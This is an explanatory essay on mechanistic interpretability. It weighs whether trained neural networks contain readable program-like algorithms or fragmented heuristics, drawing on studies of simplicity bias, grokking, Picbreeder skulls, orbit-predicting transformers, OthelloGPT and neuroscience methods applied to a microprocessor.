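A network that can represent a program may still memorise its training data instead. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. Networks can fit these labels with zero error, as Louis (2025) recounts in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*. No rule connects the pictures to random labels, so the networks must have memorised them. When trained on the true labels, the same kind of network classifies new pictures well.

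This result rules out the idea that networks generalise because they are too small to memorise. Furman explains it by a preference for simplicity. Training finds a short program that fits the true labels, but it ends up with a long one for the random labels because no short program fits them. The experiment is consistent with this account, but a preference for any other property that the true labels have and random ones lack would produce the same outcome.

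Simplicity here can't mean having few parameters. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the model that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the data.

### A bias towards simple functions

Very small networks allow a better measure, because researchers can work with the whole set of functions they might compute. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used networks that take seven bits and output one, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

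In practice, simple functions turn up again and again. Earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found that the probability of a function $f$ falls off exponentially with its complexity $K(f)$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $K$ depends on how much a compression method can shrink the list of the function's 128 outputs. A function that always outputs 0 has a very low $K$, while one whose outputs look random has a high $K$.

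Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias toward simple functions in random networks is related to success in trained ones. They varied the strength of the bias using networks with a smooth cut-off called tanh, in which the bias weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The weakly biased networks made significantly more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner with no bias, which picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half, did no better than chance.

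The weakly biased networks also strongly favoured simple functions, but they did much worse because their bias was too weak to offset the larger number of complex functions. Ten more bits of complexity mean about a thousand times as many functions. If each of those is also a thousand times less likely, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this balance in the strongly biased networks. If each of the more complex functions were only 30 times less likely, the network would usually compute a complex one.

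This is good evidence for a preference, because the researchers manipulated the preference itself and saw generalisation change. But a seven-bit problem is very small. A bias towards simplicity also helps only when the right answer is simple, since all learners do equally badly on average across all possible targets. Furman accepts that his account therefore also requires the problems people care about to have simple solutions. One commenter doubted that simplicity could fully explain generalisation even then, because architecture and training on altered copies of images also affect how well networks generalise.

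The same commenter raised an objection that matters more for the comparison with software. $K$ describes a list of outputs, so the experiments show a preference for simple mathematical functions, not necessarily for short programs. A complete lookup table and a clever procedure can compute the same function. Furman replied that there is a middle level between the weights and the function, which he calls the effective program. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways have different gradients nearby, so training can treat them differently. He is right, but the Boolean experiments measured only outputs, so they can't show which program a network used.

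### When memorising costs more than a rule

One kind of preference does act on the way a network computes its answers. Engineers often add weight decay to training, a penalty on large weights. The total loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}$ is high when the network gives the correct answers a low probability, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}$ by raising the scores of the correct answers. That usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it gets high scores from small weights, and argue that training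 with weight decay strengthens efficient circuits at the expense of others.

A circuit that memorises has to change for nearly every new example, whereas a general rule already covers the new example. Suppose a rule adds 100 units of penalty regardless of the number of examples, and memorising adds one unit per example. Memorising then has the smaller penalty for 50 examples but the larger one for 5,000. The penalties are equal at 100 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this case.

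Varma and colleagues use this to explain grokking, in which a network first gets only its training examples right and then, after much more training, gets new ones right too, as the modular addition network did. They argue that the network memorises first because that is quicker to learn, and later shifts to the more efficient rule.

The theory also predicted behaviour that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported. A network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it is then trained on a dataset below the critical size. It did, and its accuracy on new examples collapsed. Near the critical size, networks should end up with a mixture of memorisation and the rule, and one such network levelled off at 83% on new examples. Predictions like these are much harder to get right by luck than an explanation of grokking after the fact.

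They also show that weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, whether or not it is an algorithm. With little data, that solution is a lookup table. A language model's training text contains both rules with many examples and facts that follow from no rule, so one would expect weight decay to leave the model with both algorithms and tables.

To check that their ingredients were enough to cause grokking, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which the "generalising" circuit was a fixed lookup table that included the test answers. It produced the same late jump in accuracy. The jump alone therefore can't prove that an algorithm has formed, and someone has to look at the weights to find out. Furman himself is unsure how far the explanation extends beyond the grokking experiments, and networks often generalise without weight decay.

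### Whether the algorithm would have parts

A preference for short or efficient solutions doesn't guarantee that they will have separate parts. The best-known experiments on how selection produces such parts come from evolution research.

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved simulated electronic circuits through random changes and selection. One goal was to compute (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w). When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits solved the problem but had no clear division into parts. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). These circuits evolved separate modules for the two XORs, which both goals need, and another part that combined the results. A modular circuit can adapt to the new goal with a few changes to the combining part, while a circuit without modules may have to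 change throughout.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that networks can become modular under a fixed goal if connections are penalised. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina with eight pixels. They selected some populations for performance alone, and in others they also penalised connections. The second group became significantly more modular and adapted faster to new tasks.

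Ordinary training has neither pressure in a clear form. The loss function stays the same throughout, and although each batch contains different examples, they all come from one mixture, so the network never has to switch goals. A large text collection does contain many tasks with subproblems in common, and using the same part of the network for several of them could save weights. The evolution experiments did not test whether training on all those tasks at once has the same effect as alternating between them.

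Weight decay can favour extra connections, even though it looks like a penalty on them. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, and a later neuron needs that signal at double strength. It could use one connection with a weight of 2 or two connections with weights of 1. A penalty on each connection would favour the single one. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for the single connection and 2 for the pair, so it favours the pair.

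Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to zero, which is much closer to a real connection cost, and the circuits were far smaller than in normally trained models. The obvious interpretation is that normal training lacks this pressure. But in similar experiments, where researchers added a penalty to encourage modularity, Furman thinks the penalty reveals modularity that already exists. It is hard to tell which interpretation is right because the penalty changes the network that training produces, so finding modularity in that network doesn't show whether it was hidden in the original.

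The commenter from program synthesis expected networks to be about as modular as organisms or artificially evolved programs, meaning very modular in many ways, "but also with a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". This was only an intuition, but it fits the evolution experiments better than the idea that simplicity alone would produce clean software functions.

### Discrete programs in continuous weights

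Furman concedes that the hypothesis isn't yet precise, because nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. One setting of the weights might run program A, while another runs program B, which lacks one of A's subroutines. If the weights change smoothly from the first setting to the second, the network's outputs also change smoothly, and there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. The network can apparently be partway between the two programs, even though programs are discrete.

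The mathematician Daniel Murfet identified the same gap years earlier in *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (2018). He observed that mathematics has good theories of programs but no proper theory of *spaces* of programs, in which one program could be near another. He quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought the idea hopeless because changing a single bit of a program can have drastic consequences. Murfet disagreed, and offered neural networks as one of two cases in which a space of programs has real mathematical content. He also noted that traditional methods for generating programs from examples had produced some short programs but failed at large ones.

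Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, may help explain why training might find short algorithms. It concerns directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. If a neuron never becomes active, for example, its outgoing weights can take any value. The network then behaves like a smaller one, although its parameter count is the same.

A toy case shows how such directions create a preference. Let two weights range from −1 to 1, and suppose the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, so that $w_2$ has no effect, they form a strip with an area of 0.04. A random setting is about 127 times as likely to land in the strip. In general, the volume of settings within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss shrinks roughly as

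$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower $\lambda$ means that more settings of the weights do the same job, which makes $\lambda$ a measure of complexity that depends on how the network uses its weights. In Bayesian learning, which weighs every setting by how well it fits the data, $\lambda$ largely determines how well a model generalises.

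Furman thinks gradient descent has a similar preference for a different reason. The gradient vanishes along directions that have no effect, so training has trouble leaving a region with such directions. But the theory's main results are about Bayesian learning, and gradient descent fails on some problems where a Bayesian learner succeeds, such as parity and pseudorandom functions. Furman also warns against concluding too quickly that training favours simplicity because it favours a low $\lambda$, since the argument can easily become circular.

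He also admits that his argument doesn't explain how a local search finds good programs at all. He speculates that programs with shared structure lie close together in weight space, and that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones. Nobody has shown that the space is arranged like this, but if it is, gradient descent could build a program one piece at a time. That would also explain why gradient descent fails on parity, where the pieces bring no improvement until they are all in place.

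### Short for a network, readable for a person

Even if all of these gaps closed and training did favour short programs, people might still be unable to recover readable source code from the networks, as Furman acknowledges. He thinks that messy-looking networks may contain programs written for an "instruction set" that researchers don't know yet, and that the networks people have managed to read are unusually legible. He cites a study in which the methods of neuroscience failed to explain a microprocessor, which certainly runs programs.

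Pressure towards short algorithms can make them harder to read. A well-compressed file looks like random bytes, because the compressor could have used any remaining pattern to shrink it further. A shorter program might also leave out things that help people read it, such as separate steps for separate purposes.

What counts as short also depends on what the network has to pay for. The tree of XOR gates computes the parity of 20 bits with 40 neurons and 115 connections. Another network does it with a single layer of 20 neurons. Each of them receives the sum $s$ of all the bits, and the output is

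$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-19)$$

which alternates between 0 and 1 as $s$ increases. This network has half as many neurons but 420 connections, so a cost on neurons favours it and a cost on connections favours the tree. A patient reader could work out that it counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd. But no neuron holds the parity of a smaller group of bits, and someone who went looking for the 19 gates of the textbook circuit would not find any.

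## The view that networks learn shortcuts and tangled duplicates

A network can compute the right answers and still be organised like spaghetti code, in which the parts of a program depend on one another in so many ways that nobody can follow it or change it safely. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to produce networks like this. They call the condition a fractured entangled representation and offer it as a hypothesis, backed by experiments on very small networks. If they are right, someone who reverse engineers a large network should expect to find many partial versions of an algorithm instead of one clean copy.

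### Copied code and side effects

A representation is fractured when a network stores one capability in several disconnected copies. The software counterpart is copied code. A program that draws a symmetrical face could call `draw(abs(x), y)`, where `abs(x)` is the distance from the middle, so that one function draws both halves. Or it could check which side a point is on and call either `draw_left(x, y)` or `draw_right(x, y)`. Both versions produce the same picture, but a programmer who wants bigger eyes has to edit the first once and the second twice, and the face becomes lopsided if the two edits don't match.

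A representation is entangled when capabilities that should be independent interfere with each other. This resembles a side effect in software, where a function returns its result but also changes something that other parts of the program use. If `draw_left` also altered a shared variable for jaw width, enlarging the left eye would move the jaw. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background.

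Their ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation, which has one copy of each capability and keeps different capabilities separate. It would look much like the modular code that reverse engineers hope to recover.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each pixel as input and returning that pixel's colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site made the next 15 by randomly altering and combining the networks behind them. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections over many generations. Nobody set a target. Visitors could continue from pictures that other people had published, and one of these lines of descent led to a picture of a skull.

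Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same computation. They then took the same architecture, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each of which used all 65,536 pixels. The result looks identical to the original. (The rewriting was necessary because gradient descent failed in all three attempts on the original, sparser architecture.)

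These networks are small enough that researchers can view each hidden neuron's complete behaviour as a picture, with one activation for each pixel. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers. Different neurons represent the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct pictures. In the trained network, the left and right halves of the pictures don't match in any of the 12 layers before the output. Its neurons show a patchwork of irregular, finely detailed patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull, and only the output layer turns them into a symmetrical skull.

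The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. Most changes keep the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the skull in ways that have no obvious meaning, and almost always breaks the symmetry. The researchers found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple, while in the trained one, a change to the background colour also changes the stem's colour. The published figures show selected weights, but the researchers released the results for all of them.

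Training networks with ordinary ReLU neurons produced similar patchworks, so the original networks' unusual activation functions, such as sine waves and bell curves, don't seem to explain the disorder. A simple change of directions is also unlikely to reveal a tidy structure that doesn't line up with the trained network's neurons. Kumar and colleagues found that the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in each layer were only slightly more orderly. Changing weights along random directions also gave meaningful variations in the bred network and distortions in the trained one. These checks don't rule out superposition, in which separating all the features would take more directions than the layer has neurons.

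The experiment proves that two networks can give the same output for every input and still be organised differently. It also proves that the architecture can hold the tidy solution, even though training produced a different one. Whether training usually misses such solutions is much less certain, because the evidence covers only three pictures, all of them bred by people. A visitor choosing among 15 variations was more likely to continue from a network whose random changes produced recognisable pictures, so it isn't surprising that people can name the effects of single weights in the final network.

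Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's evolutionary method a fixed target picture. The resulting networks needed significantly more neurons and connections than the originals bred by visitors. This suggests that aiming at a target may matter more than the optimization method. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so its later details developed within a network that already computed both sides the same way.

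### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole picture to everything a language model would say in response to every possible prompt. The comparison is useful, but the two networks are trained differently. The skull network is trained on every possible input at every step, so it never has to generalise and gains nothing from encoding the skull's symmetry. If it had to draw the right half after training on only the left, a single description of both halves would help a great deal. A language model constantly has to handle new sentences. It also has to fit a huge variety of material into a limited number of weights, so duplicates are a greater disadvantage than in a network that stores one picture.

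The direct evidence about language models is limited. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. Kumar and colleagues infer that these models used different procedures in different contexts. Other explanations are possible. GPT-3 might have had one adding procedure that received the wrong numbers when the objects were animals. GPT-4o might have failed with sentences because the words near a replaced word have to agree with it grammatically, which isn't true of numbers in a list.

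GPT-4 adds the animals correctly. It might have merged its procedures for adding, or it might only have learned better versions of separate procedures for more kinds of object. The skull experiment shows why correct answers can't settle this. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computation, and Kumar and colleagues cite studies that did so and found collections of heuristics in language-model arithmetic.

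Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, develops the hypothesis mathematically. The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so training does little to favour an arrangement whose parts can be edited separately. Such an arrangement behaves differently from a tangled one only when someone intervenes on the parts. This explains why training can leave a network fractured and entangled, but not why it would favour that outcome over a tidy arrangement with the same loss. Thomas leaves experiments to future work.

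### Lowering the loss one rule at a time

A reason to expect fragments comes from the way gradient descent works. Suppose the loss is the sum of squared errors over the training examples, as it is, up to a constant factor, for the skull. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w}$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$ and $y_i$ is the correct answer. Each term contains the error on one example. If the left eye of the skull is too light, training adjusts whichever weights would darken it. Nothing in the formula compares the left eye with the right one or rewards the network for drawing them in the same way. Once the errors reach zero, so does the slope, and the network keeps whatever arrangement it has.

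Suppose that the training data contain 100 kinds of problem in equal numbers, and one general procedure would solve them all. A heuristic that solves a single kind removes 1% of the errors as soon as it works. The general procedure may have several steps that don't reduce errors until all of them are in place, as with parity. Once the network has 90 heuristics, completing the general procedure would remove only the last 10% of the errors. So the heuristics are easier to learn, and each one reduces the benefit of learning the general procedure.

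Kumar and colleagues describe how this could happen with arithmetic. A language model's training text contains both calculus and basic arithmetic from the start, whereas schools teach arithmetic first. The model needs some arithmetic for calculus problems before it has learned a reliable general method, so training may build a separate, makeshift version of arithmetic for calculus.

The argument depends on general procedures being hard to reach in small steps, but some of them are not hard to reach this way. It also leaves out weight decay, which can replace special cases with a general rule after training errors are gone, as in the grokking experiments. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect heuristics to appear first, but it doesn't show that they remain.

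### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts the motion of planets would learn the law behind that motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly in systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average).

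Under Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to output this force, using 1% of the true values for our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Across five samples of those predictions, the search found five different wrong formulas, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance.

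As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained it on the same force data. The symbolic regression then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the force data and the search were good enough to recover it. The orbit network also failed in a simpler setting with only two bodies of similar mass per system.

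The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it had pieced together heuristics for particular tasks. But the five formulas describe one network's predictions, so they are better evidence that those predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five laws. Predicting the orbits also doesn't require calculating forces. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every planet moved in an exact ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described before Newton. A network that used past positions to work out the ellipse and predict the next position on it would have a general rule for its task, though not the one the researchers tested for.

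Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that networks can learn such a rule. They traced part of the original network's failure to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and assigned each bin its own token. The tokens start with random vectors, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are initially no more similar than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four fuzzy clumps. With positions represented this inaccurately, the network can't reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

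Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's current position relative to the sun and $GM$ sets the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path toward the sun. The researchers then tested how accurately they could read the force, or the size and shape of the ellipse, from the network's activations:

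| Positions the network could see | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer view also predicted orbits more accurately. It apparently had no reason to use forces, since ellipses worked better.

These readouts show that the information is present in the activations, but showing that the network uses it would require patching. The new experiments also used simpler data, so the original network may still have relied on heuristics. Even so, the experiments weaken the inference from "it did not learn Newton's law" to "it learned no general rule". Someone reverse engineering a program can make the same mistake by looking only for the textbook algorithm.

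### Local rules for Othello

In Othello, two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change sides. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. More than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations with over 99% accuracy, and that editing those activations changed its predictions. The network therefore has something like variables for the squares.

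The way it computes those variables looks less like a textbook program. One neuron follows a rule for a single part of the board: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as that player's pieces. The rule is a heuristic because it ignores who owned the pieces before the move. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the new piece traps nothing along that line, and other neurons have to correct the rule's output.

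Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares and the last move. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-predicted neurons with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

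They also removed the neurons associated with one line that can make a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made it legal, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in most positions the network still gave the move some probability without them, so it must have other ways of recognising it. According to work that Singh and colleagues cite, some of its other mechanisms don't follow rules of this kind.

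A programmer would write one rule for trapping pieces and apply it to every square in all eight directions. The network instead seems to have many separate detectors. A corner alone needs 18 cases, since the line can run along a row, a column or a diagonal and trap between one and six pieces. But a transformer, which reuses its weights for every move in the list, has no built-in way to reuse them for every square. The network also can't update the board one move at a time, as a program would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for steps that depend on one another. Combining many local clues at once may be close to the best method available to it.

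Repetition in a binary can be equally misleading. Compilers often write out the body of a loop several times to make the program run faster, although the source code contains it only once. A reader who understands one copy understands them all, and nearly the same is true of the rotated curve detectors in InceptionV1. The two halves of the trained skull are much harder to understand, because explaining how the network draws one reveals little about how it draws the other. Local rules and tangled duplicates are therefore different problems for interpretability. Many of OthelloGPT's neurons are readable individually, even though together they form an inelegant program.

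Vafa and colleagues found another kind of shortcut in networks trained on Othello. They trained one further to output the whole board. Even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched the real ones. They suggest the network recovers "enough of" the board to choose a legal move. Training on Othello moves can still help with other tasks. A transformer trained this way learned to judge which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same architecture starting from random weights.

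### Whether more data would merge the rules

Defenders of the comparison with software can reply that scale and varied data make separate rules more likely to merge. With more cases to handle, a shared rule takes less of the network's capacity than separate ones, and varied data expose heuristics that fail outside their usual context. Kumar and colleagues think a network trained on many skulls might at some point begin to represent symmetry once for all of them, and that grokking might be an example of such a change.

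They also give reasons for doubt. Nobody knows how often grokking happens when a model learns thousands of skills at once. Even if rules merge for common problems, they may stay separate at the frontier of knowledge because data are scarce there. Using fewer weights also doesn't guarantee useful parts. For example, the most compact network for drawing one skull doesn't need a weight that opens the mouth, because the mouth never moves in its training data.

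Researchers could test the reply by extending the skull experiment, training networks on two skulls, then four, then eight. They could check whether symmetrical neurons appear in the early layers and whether changing one weight affects both sides of the face. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on growing numbers of skulls as future work.

Researchers could look for the running total in a language model as it adds pencils, then patch that total into a problem about chickens. If the answer changes to match the new total, both problems use the same representation of it at that point. If the patch works between two pencil problems but has no effect on the chicken problem, the model probably has separate copies. Removing the components that add pencils would be less informative, because it could also break a separate copy that is tangled with them. Researchers would have to run the patching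 test on common and rare subjects in models of several sizes. If scale merges rules in general, larger models should share more of their procedures even for rare subjects. If Kumar and colleagues are right, sharing should grow mainly where training data are plentiful.

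## The view that organisms or minds are better comparisons than software

InceptionV1 learned to process left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, and OthelloGPT learned local rules, without anyone programming them to do so. Some researchers conclude that software is a poor comparison for trained networks, even if the networks contain mechanisms. They prefer to compare networks with organisms, which also work without a designer, or with minds, which psychologists study without tracing every nerve cell.

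### Mechanisms without an author

The biological comparison was part of circuits research from the start. Olah and colleagues introduced circuits as a "cellular biology of deep learning", and modelled their main claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the basic unit of living things but wrong that cells form much as crystals do. They mention his mistake because their own claims might also turn out to be false. They also borrowed the idea of a motif, which in biology is a pattern that recurs in many networks of genes or nerve cells. One example is how the dog circuit handles two cases separately and then combines them. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than single circuits, because understanding one motif helps with every network that contains it.

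In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use biology to frame their whole study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They argue that simple training algorithms produce intricate mechanisms, much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. They compare features to cells but warn against taking this too literally, because biologists know what a cell is, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes with the tools researchers use.

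In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. The developers of a language model only set the conditions for its growth, like a gardener who chooses a plant's species, water and trellis but can't predict its exact shape. So a network, unlike a compiled program, has no programmer whose intentions a reader could recover.

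Nobody designed the heart, but physiologists can explain what each valve does. Nobody designed the internal parts of a neural network either, so there is less reason to expect them to be tidy, but they may still exist. Lindsey and colleagues still describe their goal as reverse engineering. The comparison with biology changes the kind of solution they are prepared to find, such as a model that works out an answer in two steps while also taking a shortcut to it.

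In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers have complete access to the system they study but don't understand it. More precise measurements are therefore unlikely to be enough to understand it.

### Too large for a short explanation

A stronger objection is that a large network may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott start from the study of complex systems, in which huge numbers of components influence one another weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of nerve cells. People often can't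 explain their own decisions either. A driver may choose one parking space over the next because of many small influences, none of which would count as the reason.

Hendrycks and Hiscott then compare the weights of an advanced model, which take up terabytes, with an explanation that someone could keep in mind, which might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. The explanation would be at least a billion times smaller. They argue that if such a short description captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago.

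Operating systems would also fail a standard based on size, since programmers understand them one part at a time. A short explanation also doesn't have to replace the thing it explains. For example, one sentence can explain how to find an article in an encyclopaedia without containing any of the articles. Much of a language model's size might similarly come from stored facts. A short account of how the model retrieves them could then be accurate even though the model couldn't be much smaller.

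Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A summary keeps the common patterns and drops rare cases, but a model may need much of its complexity for those cases, and they are often where the risks lie. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers, gives an example. Suppose researchers replace part of a model with an explanation of it, then measure how much of the model's ability to predict text survives, compared with a baseline that uses little more than word frequencies. One participant estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of this ability would perform no better than the older GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 90% could therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable.

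Another participant replied that the important differences between the two models may lie in a few places, so an explanation could cover those without accounting for 98% of everything. Replacing a component can also disturb the rest of the model, which makes a correct explanation look worse than it is. The 98% was a rough figure that the participant meant to check. But the exchange shows that an average score can't establish whether an explanation covers rare behaviour, and the same is true of faithfulness.

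Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and take this as evidence that the organisation of the components matters more than any single one. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the residual stream lets a transformer lose a layer without losing everything the earlier layers computed. Redundancy also doesn't make a system's parts impossible to understand, as the backups in aircraft show.

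### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

We can't easily judge whether a method has explained a brain or a large network, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. Processors from this family were used in the Apple I and the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved a chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on that map can run the original games while recording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

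The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. First they imitated studies of brain lesions by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still ran. A little under half of the transistors made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. The chip's transistors help with general operations, such as adding two numbers, and a fault can stop one game and spare another because the games use those operations differently. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

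The recordings were also misleading. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn, much as some nerve cells respond to brightness, although no transistor serves to represent brightness. Averages over regions of the chip resembled signals that neuroscientists record from brains. A search for a few patterns behind all the activity did better, finding traces of the chip's clock and of the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy an engineer would use to explain the chip, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form larger units such as adders and registers.

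Critics of interpretability see the study as a warning about methods. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* stresses that interventions failed to explain how the processor worked, even though a flow chart of its operations existed all along. Ablation is a kind of lesion, and a list of images that activate a neuron is a kind of recording, so interpretability is open to the same mistakes. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a mistake that researchers made with the language model BERT. One of its neurons seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one collection of sentences, but in another collection it responded most strongly to a different kind of sentence.

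The same results also support the comparison with software. Furman cites the study because the chip was running a program, yet it looked disordered to people who examined it at the wrong level. Jonas and Kording themselves blame methods that researchers apply "naïvely". Patching the carry inside the chip's adder would reveal more about addition than any lesion, but only to an experimenter who already suspected there was a carry.

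Neither side can settle the matter with this study, because a chip is designed with a clear hierarchy. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain has one, and the same is true of a large network. Each game was also a separate program in a cartridge, so even a perfect account of the processor would have left out the rules of Donkey Kong. If a language model is more like a processor that runs its prompt, as Karpathy suggested, an account of its weights could be incomplete in the same way.

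### Starting from behaviour

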